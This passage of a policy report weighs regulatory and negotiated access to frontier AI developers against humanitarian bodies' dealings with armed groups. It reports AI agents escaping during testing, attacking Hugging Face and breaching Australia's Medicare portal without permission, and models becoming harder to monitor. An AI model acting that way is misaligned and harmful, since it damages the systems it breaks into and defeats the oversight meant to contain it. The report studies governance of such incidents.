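On paper, this exceeds the deepest level of access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme and comes close to the parity with internal testers that Apollo wants from developers. The provider also cannot set the scope, as OpenAI could when it agreed on seven questions with METR. However, the regulation requires the Commission to consider any contract an expert has had with a provider in the previous 12 months. That protects against conflicts of interest, but the few people who know how to test frontier models have often learned by working with the companies that make them.

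Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers during talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, but only if there is both a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

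The Commission can back all of these steps with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The text of Article 101 at ai-act-law.eu applies the same ceiling to companies that refuse information or access, although Christoph gives a lower one for them, of 1% or €7.5 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

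The Act is weaker on stopping and repair than these figures suggest. Withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop its developer from training it or using it internally in California. As for repair, the EU shelved planned liability rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers responsible for harm. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, now warn of gaps in the law.

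### The first four months

The AI Office used its new powers quickly. It almost certainly sent the first requests on 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. Mondaq gives the date as Saturday 29 August, three days after Euractiv's story. The mistake may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, published that weekend.

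In its requests on safety and security, the Commission asked how developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. Other requests concerned copyright. The Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had not received one because her officials were already in close dialogue with them. Those companies avoided a formal demand by cooperating, which is how a complement to enforcement should work.

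Even the formal demand was mild. Its title was "Simple request for information", and Euractiv explained that a company would risk a fine only if it ignored both this request and a second one.

The exchange over the summer's break-ins by AI agents was more revealing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before going public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They did so in July, before the Commission could fine anyone, so access without enforcement had produced timely information about serious events. But in October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to the two companies, having found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

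On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Virkkunen, quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), said the companies had been filing the incident reports the Act requires, but that her officials still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

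Even a regulator with legal powers had partly failed the information test in the table three months after gaining them. It was still in a better position than a voluntary evaluator, because it could ask the same question again under threat of a fine.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation of a model or an order to withdraw one.

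Any proceedings will probably begin with an argument about whether the Act applies, because the agents escaped during testing and the Act exempts some research. Benifei and his colleagues say that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act does not apply during testing but starts to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the courts accept this reading, the Commission can act after an escape but has little power to prevent one.

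### American states and Congress

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They also have to send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

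New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties are similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect by requiring safety audits. An audit requirement is closer to compulsory examination than a publication requirement is, though how close depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may inspect.

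The state laws have one advantage over the European Act. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, so California officials can reach them without crossing a border, and the state has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. But the laws mostly require developers to disclose information. A $1 million penalty is trivial for companies of this size, and SB 53 gives no official the power to block a model that its developer has honestly described as dangerous.

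The proposals in Congress would change that, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, but they differ in who has to act first.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so an official could keep it off the market by withholding approval. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have to make their case model by model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.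 It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, making it the only one of the three to directly address the race between developers. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would need strong evidence about a model that they might have had only days to examine. Under Schiff's bill, the same uncertainty would count against the developer. Arbitrary decisions by officials are a real concern because so much of the current federal review is secret, and a court hearing would protect companies from them, but it would also make it hard to block a model quickly.

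According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the prospects for these bills improved in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. President Trump still opposes regulation and can veto a bill.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

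The missing function was compelling developers to disclose information. Negotiated access could hardly have replaced it, because evaluators examine the models and questions their agreement covers. Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government had not noticed the break-in, and nobody outside OpenAI could ask for the records of a breach without knowing it had happened.

For the same reason, a power to request information would not have been enough. An Australian version of Article 91 would have let officials demand answers from OpenAI in June, but they would have had no reason to do so. They needed a rule requiring the developer to notify the victim and the victim's government within a few days of discovering that one of its agents had entered a system without permission. Data breach laws usually require notice from the organisation that held the data, which may not know that anyone broke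 in.

Existing AI laws would not have imposed this duty either. The incidents that SB 53 makes reportable include loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A break-in with minor effects probably falls outside the definition, and even if it were reportable, the report would have gone to California's government, not Australia's. Reports required by the EU similarly go to its AI Office. A government that wants to learn of harm within its borders needs either its own law or an agreement with a regulator that receives the reports.

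If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, a deadline with a penalty would probably have led it to tell the Australian government within days. If it discovered the breach only when it searched its old records, the deadline would not have started until then. In that case, Australia also needed a rule requiring developers to monitor their agents well enough to notice a break-in. Virkkunen's remark that companies do not always know what their agents are doing suggests that late discovery is common.

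The other functions mattered less for Medicare. There was little damage to repair, and stopping the agent in September would have been pointless. Across the industry, though, the delay may have done more harm. A warning in June would have come weeks before hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and might have led someone to ask how OpenAI was containing them.

Australia is an outside state in this case, so its options are limited. Its parliament could make prompt notification a condition of selling AI services in the country and fine companies that don't comply. OpenAI has customers there and would probably obey. A developer with no Australian business would have less reason to comply and could do just as much damage.

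### Where enforcement falls short

The EU has few people who can use its legal powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published days before the powers took effect, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff. The Commission was adding 38 people to the office, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and by October the whole office employed about 125. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. A regulator that compels a company to hand over everything may receive more than its staff can read, as METR did at OpenAI.

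A right of access also does not guarantee early access. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model following US export control orders, The New Indian Express reported, and an EU official admitted that the problem could recur. AISI has no statutory powers, yet it regularly tests American models before release. A good relationship with the developer has so far been more useful for learning what a new model can do than a right that another government can obstruct. This is the best evidence for the view that negotiated access is enough, though it concerns only the first of the five functions.

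Legal procedure also takes time. A provider that receives preliminary findings from the Commission has at least 21 days to respond, and can then ask to see the file. These safeguards are reasonable before a fine that could run to billions, but they are slow compared with the pace of AI releases. The closest precedent Christoph cites is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's rules taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. He argues that the platforms still took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings. If so, deterrence can begin well before the first penalty, provided companies expect one eventually.

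It is uncertain whether developers expect a sanction from the AI Office. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. The Commission's strongest sanction, removing a model from the market, would also deprive European businesses of a tool they use. Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early for this reason. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

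Rules can also go out of date while officials are still learning to apply them. Thresholds based on computing power are especially likely to, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by controlling chips, and looks for the "enforcement breaking point", the amount of computing power below which a given measure stops working. As the amount needed for a violation fell, inspectors could still monitor chips in declared facilities and track new ones from the factory, but finding hidden facilities would become intractable. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

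That limit does not yet protect the leading developers, whose data centres are far larger and whose addresses are public. It matters more for developers that reach the same capabilities later with fewer chips. Regulators might not know that such a developer exists, and it would have no reason to invite an evaluator in.

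## How humanitarian bodies engage armed groups, and with what results

For more than 150 years, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked to enter places it has no power to enter, many of them controlled by armed groups. In the ICRC's usage, an armed group is one that is not a state but can cause violence of humanitarian concern. A government usually claims authority over such a group but is often fighting it, so its officials cannot cross the front line. The ICRC has no troops or warrants, so it negotiates with the group's commanders. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) traces the practice back to 1871, when Henry Dunant, one of the ICRC's founders, approached leaders of the Paris Commune about releasing hostages.

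### From an offer of help to a prison visit

The ICRC's legal basis for engaging armed groups is Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and covers wars in which at least one side is not a state. It requires every party to treat people who are not fighting, including prisoners, humanely. It also allows an impartial humanitarian body such as the ICRC to offer its services to the parties, but it does not oblige a commander to accept. Bongard and Somer point out that the article has no provision for monitoring. The ICRC's position is stronger in wars between states, where the Conventions entitle it to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians.

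Common Article 3 also provides that applying it does not change the legal status of the parties to a conflict. A government can therefore tolerate talks with rebels without conceding that the rebels are legitimate. But both sides often treat negotiation as a form of recognition anyway, according to *Overcoming Power Asymmetry in Humanitarian Negotiations with Armed Groups* (Clements, 2018), which reviews cases from more than 25 years of humanitarian work. The prospect of recognition gives armed groups a reason to talk, which is also why governments may object.

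To make first contact, delegates have to find someone whose orders the fighters will obey. In Bosnia in 1993, the leaders of the main armed groups signed an agreement to let aid through, but it had little effect on the men at the checkpoints. Clements describes similar trouble in Afghanistan, where Taliban field commanders were often more hostile to aid agencies than their leaders were. The ICRC also tries to reach groups with no territory to visit, such as the dozens of civilian hacker groups that now take part in wars. It has published eight rules for them and is trying to start direct talks with the most important ones.

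The next step is a security guarantee. The group promises not to attack or abduct the ICRC's staff and orders its fighters to comply, so the staff's safety depends on the people they are about to question.

Before it visits detainees, the ICRC asks whoever holds them to accept a standard set of conditions. Delegates must be able to see all the detainees within the ICRC's remit and every part of the premises those detainees use. They choose whom to interview and hold the interviews in private. They record the detainees' names and can come back as often as they think necessary. If the authority rejects these conditions, the ICRC will not normally begin visits.

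The conditions make it harder to deceive the visitors. In private, prisoners may describe beatings they would not mention in front of a guard. Once delegates have a prisoner's name, they can ask for that person on the next visit, which makes it riskier for the group to kill or hide them. Repeat visits let delegates check whether detention conditions have improved and whether anyone has been punished for talking.

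A visit usually begins and ends with a conversation with the person in charge. Delegates describe the problems they have found and ask for specific changes, and they may put the same points in writing to more senior commanders. The ICRC calls these requests representations and keeps them confidential, mainly to preserve its access and protect detainees. If nothing changes, delegates can appeal to someone higher up, return to check or stop visiting.

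Both the ICRC and the armed group gain from the arrangement. The ICRC can check on the group's prisoners, carry messages to their families and press for better treatment. The group may receive medical help for people in its territory and news of its own members in government prisons, which the ICRC also visits. The group can also present itself as a responsible authority. When the group and the government want to release prisoners, they can use the ICRC as an intermediary, since both already know it.

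### Bargaining from weakness

Aid agencies usually need an agreement more urgently than the armed group does. Clements examines negotiations by many kinds of humanitarian organisations, mostly about delivering aid rather than visiting prisoners, and finds several reasons for the agencies' weakness. People go hungry while the talks continue, so the agencies come under growing pressure to make concessions. Their staff change jobs often, which can let a group reopen points it had already conceded. Agencies also contradict each other, and the governments that fund them often care more about security or a peace deal than about access.

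The law adds little pressure. When Clements was writing, the International Criminal Court had never prosecuted anyone for obstructing humanitarian access, and the relevant war crime applied only to wars between states. Negotiators told researchers they seldom mentioned the law.

Humanitarian agencies and armed groups may also disagree about what is fair. The agencies try to give most to those in greatest need. In Bosnia, Serb forces wanted aid distributed by population. The areas they held received 30% of the food, matching the Serbs' share of the pre-war population, although needs were far greater elsewhere. Clements cites another historian of the operation, however, who believes need mostly determined the shares. In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA demanded half of all relief, even though the government's territory contained far more people in need, and the talks eventually collapsed.

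An agency that withdraws because it is offered bad terms harms the people it came to help. A medical charity in Myanmar accepted increasingly tight restrictions because hundreds of its patients would have died without treatment. When the UN's refugee agency suspended its work in Bosnia in early 1993, the UN secretary-general overruled it within days, which gave the warring parties less reason to take later threats of withdrawal seriously.

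Agencies still win concessions. They can appeal to a group's interests, agree on a common position so that the group cannot play them off against each other, or ask a friendly government to apply pressure. They can also threaten to speak out, as one aid official in the Democratic Republic of the Congo did when he warned militias that if they blocked the road, he would tell the world and their own people. Public criticism helped bring Hamas back to talks about access to Gaza in 2012.

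Armed escorts and public criticism can both backfire. Armed escorts from UN missions in Bosnia and Angola opened roads for a while, but they made the humanitarian agencies look like part of a political operation, which later reduced their access. Public criticism worked on UNITA while the movement still wanted international respect, but later it only made UNITA more hostile.

UNITA's history also suggests that military strength does not decide these negotiations. By 1994, access to its territory was no longer a problem. Five years later UNITA was much weaker, yet no relief organisation could get in. It had stopped caring what outsiders or Angolan civilians thought of it, so the agencies had nothing left to offer it or threaten it with.

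### How many groups will talk

The ICRC surveys its field offices every year about their relations with armed groups. Its adviser on armed groups, Matthew Bamber-Zryd, published the 2025 results, which cover 383 groups. The ICRC was in contact with 64% of them. It was in contact with 82% of the groups that are legally parties to an armed conflict, and so bound by the laws of war, and with 54% of the rest. Parties to a conflict tend to hold territory more firmly and do more of the governing there, and the ICRC gives them priority.

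The ICRC's *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025), a news release about the same survey, reports contact with "around three-quarters of these groups". "These groups" could mean the parties to armed conflict mentioned in the previous sentence or all 383 groups, but the survey's figures for them are 82% and 64%, and neither closely matches three-quarters. The survey's percentages are safer to use.

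An armed group in contact with a humanitarian body may agree to let a food convoy through but never discuss its prisoners. The ICRC discusses access and security guarantees with 60% of the groups, but it raises specific concerns with only 28% about how they treat people. It runs sessions on the laws of war with 29%.

The survey also asked what gets in the way.

| Obstacle | Makes engagement impossible | Restricts it |
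|---|---|---|
| Insecurity | 13% of groups | 41% |
| The ICRC's own money, staff and priorities | 6% | 42% |
| Barriers imposed by states | 9% | 33% |
| The group's reluctance | 2% | 25% |

States hamper the ICRC's work with 42% of armed groups, partly by listing groups as terrorist, which can make dealing with them illegal or politically risky. Governments have listed about a quarter of the groups in the countries where those groups operate, and Bamber-Zryd reports that the listings affect engagement with 18% of all groups.

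In the ICRC's experience, armed groups rarely refuse contact outright. Insecurity, state restrictions and the ICRC's own lack of resources do more to prevent it. The low figure for reluctance therefore contradicts the excuse donors and governments often give for not supporting talks with armed groups, that the groups would refuse. But the answers come from the ICRC's own offices, which cannot know how willing a group would be if fighting has kept them from ever reaching it. The question is also about willingness to engage, which is much easier for a group than changing its behaviour.

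### A pledge for groups that cannot sign treaties

Only states can join most treaties on the conduct of war, so armed groups have to follow rules they had no part in making. This was an obvious gap in the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because more armed groups than governments were using such mines. Campaigners against landmines founded Geneva Call, a Swiss non-governmental organisation, to fill this gap. It offers armed groups a deed of commitment, a public pledge to follow a particular humanitarian rule and accept monitoring.

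Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* lists five deeds. The first, on mines, dates from 2000, and the others cover children, sexual violence, health care and starvation. A group's political and military leaders sign in the room in Geneva's city hall where governments adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and the canton of Geneva keeps a copy. The group must accept the text as it stands. Before it signs, its chain of command must work well enough for orders to reach every level, and Geneva Call's staff must be able to travel freely in the territory the group controls.

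Armed groups that sign the mine deed promise not only to refrain from using mines but also to destroy their stocks, help with clearance and punish members who disobey. Geneva Call and the group agree on a plan with a date for each step, such as issuing an order or training fighters. In return, the group gets advice, training and a ceremony like those held for states, although the deeds rule out any change in its legal status. Geneva Call's *Official DoC Protecting health care in armed conflict* (2023) also commits signatories to encourage other groups to join.

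Geneva Call monitors compliance through the group's own progress reports, information from outside organisations and local people, and its own field missions. When Geneva Call hears of a violation, it investigates, raises the matter privately with the group's leadership and asks for a remedy. Its only sanction is publicity. In the worst cases it could suspend talks, publish the violations and disown the deed, but it says it has never done so.

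By February 2012, 41 groups had signed the mine deed, and they had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines. Bongard and Somer, who both worked for Geneva Call, called the signatories' record good, with conclusive evidence of a breach of the ban in only one case. But how reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly the groups were monitored, and in January 2011 Bongard told outside researchers that Geneva Call had not yet carried out its monitoring missions systematically or regularly.

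*Preserving Humanity on All Fronts*, Geneva Call's annual report for 2025, shows much wider activity. Geneva Call dealt with 186 armed groups and authorities that govern without full recognition, and trained more than 6,500 of their members. It obtained 15 new written commitments in six countries. At least eight of these were unilateral declarations, a looser kind of pledge that a group may make as a first step towards a deed. Geneva Call also carried out nine comprehensive reviews of existing commitments and held eight confidential sessions to discuss the findings with armed groups. Nine full reviews is a small number for a system that relies on monitoring, even though not all of the 186 have signed anything.

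Some of the reported changes would matter a great deal. A member of an armed group in Myanmar told evaluators that the group had stopped executing captured fighters and banned underage recruitment. According to Geneva Call, the separatist group BRN in Thailand tightened its age checks and began punishing child recruitment. In Sudan's Blue Nile state, residents' sense of safety rose from 2.5 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. These results come from the groups themselves or from surveys without a comparison area, so it is hard to know what would have happened without Geneva Call. Colombian law prohibits Geneva Call from talking to armed groups, so it trains village leaders to negotiate instead.

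### Whether a pledge restrains the group that signs it

A group that has already given up mines loses nothing by promising not to use them. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, for instance, had stopped using mines before it signed the deed in 2001. If many signatories are like this, they will use fewer mines than other groups even if the deed has no effect. But Geneva Call mostly approaches groups that use mines, so its signatories may look no better than other groups even if the deed has restrained them.

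Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, tried to separate these effects, starting with a model of why governments and armed groups would sign. In the model, a government first decides whether to join the Ottawa Convention, and the armed group then decides whether to sign the deed. If the group signs and the government has not joined, the government can decide again whether to join. Finally, each signatory decides whether to comply.

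Giving up mines makes a side weaker, and its enemy gains by the same amount. Breaking a promise to give them up avoids that loss but harms the side in a different way if monitors find out. In the model, exposure would hurt one type of player twice as much as giving up mines, so that type complies. Exposure would hurt the other type only half as much as giving up mines, so it signs and cheats. Neither side knows which type it is facing. The government also gains reputation by signing first, and loses twice that amount if the group signs and the government does not.

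A group therefore has no reason to sign after its government has, because the government's decision is already made and the group would lose something and gain nothing. A group that signs first may shame the government into giving up mines too. Suppose the government would follow, and let *p* be the chance that it then keeps its word. Let *w*<sub>A</sub> be the armed group's loss from giving up mines, and *w*<sub>G</sub> the government's loss, which is also the group's gain. An honest group signs if *p* × *w*<sub>G</sub> is greater than *w*<sub>A</sub>. A cheating group loses only half of *w*<sub>A</sub>, so it needs only half the chance of success. If mines are worth twice as much to the government as to the group, an honest group signs when *p* is above one half and a cheating group signs when *p* is above one quarter. Between those values only a cheating group signs, so in this model a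 signature can be a sign of bad faith.

To test the model, Gleditsch and colleagues collected data on 666 dyad-years, each pairing one government with one armed group in one year, from the places where Geneva Call worked between 2000 and 2009. As the model predicted, groups signed more often when their government had not joined the treaty, in 11 of 126 such pairs compared with 2 of 56 where the government had already joined. But several other predictions failed. For example, democratic governments were not clearly more likely to sign.

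The simplest comparison, based on 266 observations, showed no difference in mine use between groups that had signed the deed and those that had not. Gleditsch and colleagues then jointly estimated whether the government signed, whether the group signed and whether the group used mines, to account for unmeasured factors that affect both signing and mine use. In this model, signing the deed significantly reduced a group's use of mines. The estimates suggest that the groups most inclined to sign were also more inclined to use mines, which would have hidden the deed's effect in the simple comparison.

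The correction had the opposite result for governments. Joining the Ottawa Convention seemed to reduce their mine use in the simple comparison, but not reliably after the correction. The estimated effect barely shrank but became much less certain, so the data do not show that the treaty failed to restrain governments.

The finding about armed groups is encouraging but fragile. It appears only in the more complicated analysis, which depends on assumptions about unmeasured factors, and few groups in the data had signed the deed. The measure of mine use is also crude because it counts every kind of mine and improvised bomb, including those a fighter sets off by remote control. The deed does not ban these, so a group could keep its promise and still count as a user. Gleditsch and colleagues used this measure because they considered it the best available.

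They suggest that the deed may work because it offers armed groups a rare chance of international recognition, or because the groups are especially vulnerable to monitoring. Armed groups can also remove mines without signing the deed. Geneva Call tried for years to persuade the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) to sign, without success, but the FARC began removing mines in 2015 as part of peace talks with the government.

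### Who admits the ICRC to prisons

A group's desire for recognition may also explain whether it lets outsiders visit its detainees. Thomson and Jo (2013), in *Legitimacy and Compliance with International Law*, examined when governments and rebels in civil wars gave the ICRC this access between 1991 and 2006. Governments were more likely to do so if they were democracies or relied on foreign aid. Rebels were more likely to do so if they had a legal political wing, relied on local support, controlled territory or had foreign backing. All of these conditions give a warring party an audience whose approval it needs. Jo's *Compliant Rebels* (2015) makes a similar argument about whether rebels kill civilians and recruit children.

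The ICRC's annual reports often do not mention whether it visited a particular group's detainees. Thomson and Jo treated silence as no visit and adjusted for the kinds of group most likely to have missing information. When they used only the cases with clear information, having a legal political wing still mattered, but there was only weak evidence that territorial control did and none that backing from abroad did. So the general argument about legitimacy is more convincing than the full list of features.

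Thomson and Jo found little sign that when one side allowed access to its detainees, the other did the same, although they called their test very rough. Some long-established groups hardly ever cooperated. The FARC and the National Liberation Army (ELN), which had both fought the Colombian government since the 1960s, each admitted the ICRC to their detainees only once in the period, and Peru's Shining Path never did.

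Holding territory seems to affect how rebels respond to the two kinds of request differently. Rebels who held territory were more likely to admit the ICRC, at least in Thomson and Jo's main analysis, but Gleditsch and colleagues found them less likely to sign the mine deed. Mines help a group defend its land, so signing means giving up something valuable. A group may give up very little by allowing a prison visit, especially if it can decide what the visitors see.

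Admitting visitors is also different from treating prisoners well. Thomson and Jo measured whether the ICRC got in, not what it found. A group that wants recognition has a reason to allow a visit whether or not it stops beating prisoners. It can hold some prisoners at a site the ICRC doesn't know about, or treat prisoners well in the places it opens and abuse civilians elsewhere. Thomson and Jo found that governments facing stronger rebels were more likely to allow prison visits, perhaps because such rebels could negotiate and win recognition. They contrast this with an earlier study, which found that governments under greater threat were more likely to kill civilians on a large scale. The same government could therefore allow prison visits while committing atrocities.

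### The visit to Theresienstadt

A prison authority that controls a visit can use it to hide the worst crimes. On 23 June 1944 an ICRC delegate, Maurice Rossel, and two Danish officials visited Theresienstadt, a ghetto and camp in German-occupied Czechoslovakia where the Nazis held Jews. A state ran this camp, but the ICRC had no more power to enter it than it would a camp run by an armed group, because the treaties of the time covered prisoners of war and did not entitle it to visit civilians in such camps.

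The SS had spent months having the prisoners paint buildings, plant gardens and rehearse performances. In May they deported about 7,500 people to Auschwitz so that the camp would look less crowded. During the visit, SS officers accompanied the visitors along a planned route. The SS had told the head of the camp's Jewish council what to say, and he described life there as though he were the mayor of an ordinary town.

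Rossel did not interview prisoners in private. He reported favourably on Theresienstadt and wrote that the Germans did not send people on from there. They had already sent tens of thousands to ghettos and killing centres further east. In the autumn of 1944 they deported more than 18,000 others to Auschwitz, where they murdered most of them.

The ICRC's present conditions would have made this deception much harder. Prisoners might have told the truth in private interviews, though frightened prisoners can stay silent even when no guard is present. A list of names and a second visit would have shown that people had vanished. The fate of the prisoners from Denmark suggests how much such attention could matter. Danish officials knew who they were and kept asking about them, while no government was asking about most of the other prisoners. The Germans did not deport the prisoners from Denmark to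 Auschwitz.

Access did more harm here than a refusal would have. If the SS had turned Rossel away, the ICRC would have learned nothing, but it would also have had no favourable report to pass on.

### When the host detains the visitors

The Houthi movement has controlled Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and much of the country's population for more than a decade. It runs ministries, courts and police, and millions of people in its territory have depended on foreign aid. It has many of the features that usually make an armed group easier to deal with. The UN worked in Houthi territory for years with the movement's consent.

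The Houthis began detaining UN employees in 2021. In June 2024 they arrested many more, along with dozens of people from charities and other organisations. They made more arrests in January 2025 and again from August 2025, after an Israeli air strike killed the Houthi prime minister. The Houthis accused staff of spying, which the UN denied. By the UN's count, they held 59 of its employees in October 2025, 69 in December and 73 by early 2026. A World Food Programme employee died in detention in February 2025.

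Those detained are Yemenis, whose families also live under Houthi rule. UN employees have legal immunity for their official work, but the UN could not make the Houthis respect it. The UN appealed publicly for the detainees' release, negotiated through intermediaries and moved its most senior official in the country from Sanaa to Aden, which the internationally recognised government controls. After the arrests of January 2025, it also suspended work in the northern province of Saada, which hurt the people it was there to help as well.

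## Where the comparison with armed groups holds and where it fails

The UN stayed in Houthi territory for years because it had no other way of reaching the people there. An evaluator who accepts narrow terms from an AI company can defend the decision in the same way, since a short visit on the company's terms may be better than none. It is then tempting to conclude that negotiated access is good enough. No published work seems to argue this at length by comparing developers with armed groups, so the argument has to be reconstructed:

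1. Where nobody can compel a party, negotiated access is the best available way to govern it.
2. The people who want access to frontier developers cannot compel them.
3. Access to a party that consents yields knowledge and some restraint.
4. Therefore, negotiated access is an adequate way to govern frontier developers.

Kris (2026), in *Non-State Entities and National Security*, instead places today's technology companies in a line with the British East India Company and the privateers of the American Revolution. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* takes TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began with steam boilers, as its model. In each case a state had authority over the private party, at least on paper. The East India Company needed a royal charter, privateers needed a government licence, and boiler owners were subject to German law. The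 comparison with armed groups is the right one if developers really are beyond anyone's control.

### From "best available" to "adequate"

The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true, because the argument also needs the premise that whatever works best without compulsion works well enough. The best available treatment for a disease may still leave most patients dead. The humanitarian record gives little support for the added premise. The UN had the best access available in northern Yemen and could not protect its own staff. The ICRC visits prisoners whom no court can help, but it also advises governments on laws for prosecuting war crimes, so it does not treat access as a replacement for law.

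Without the extra premise, the argument shows only that access is a useful stopgap where compulsion is impossible. Even there, access can be worse than none, as at Theresienstadt, where a visit did more harm than a refusal would have done. Negotiated access is therefore the best option only for visitors who can turn down bad terms.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government can compel developers, and in 2026 it twice used that power against Anthropic. The first dispute concerned the company's contracts with the Pentagon, which prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

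The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the undisputed facts. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential and make it supply Claude without restrictions. The act lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

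Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing even non-military business with the company. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) noted that governments had historically kept such labels for Chinese and Russian companies. It also warned that losing all commercial ties with the Pentagon's suppliers would put Anthropic out of business, because it relies on Amazon for cloud storage and Nvidia for chips.

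The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached conflicting results. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, without giving the company a chance to respond first. The judge, Rita Lin, did not believe that officials feared sabotage. They had considered declaring Anthropic essential days before they called it a threat, and immediately after calling it a threat they were still pursuing a contract and saying "we are very close here".

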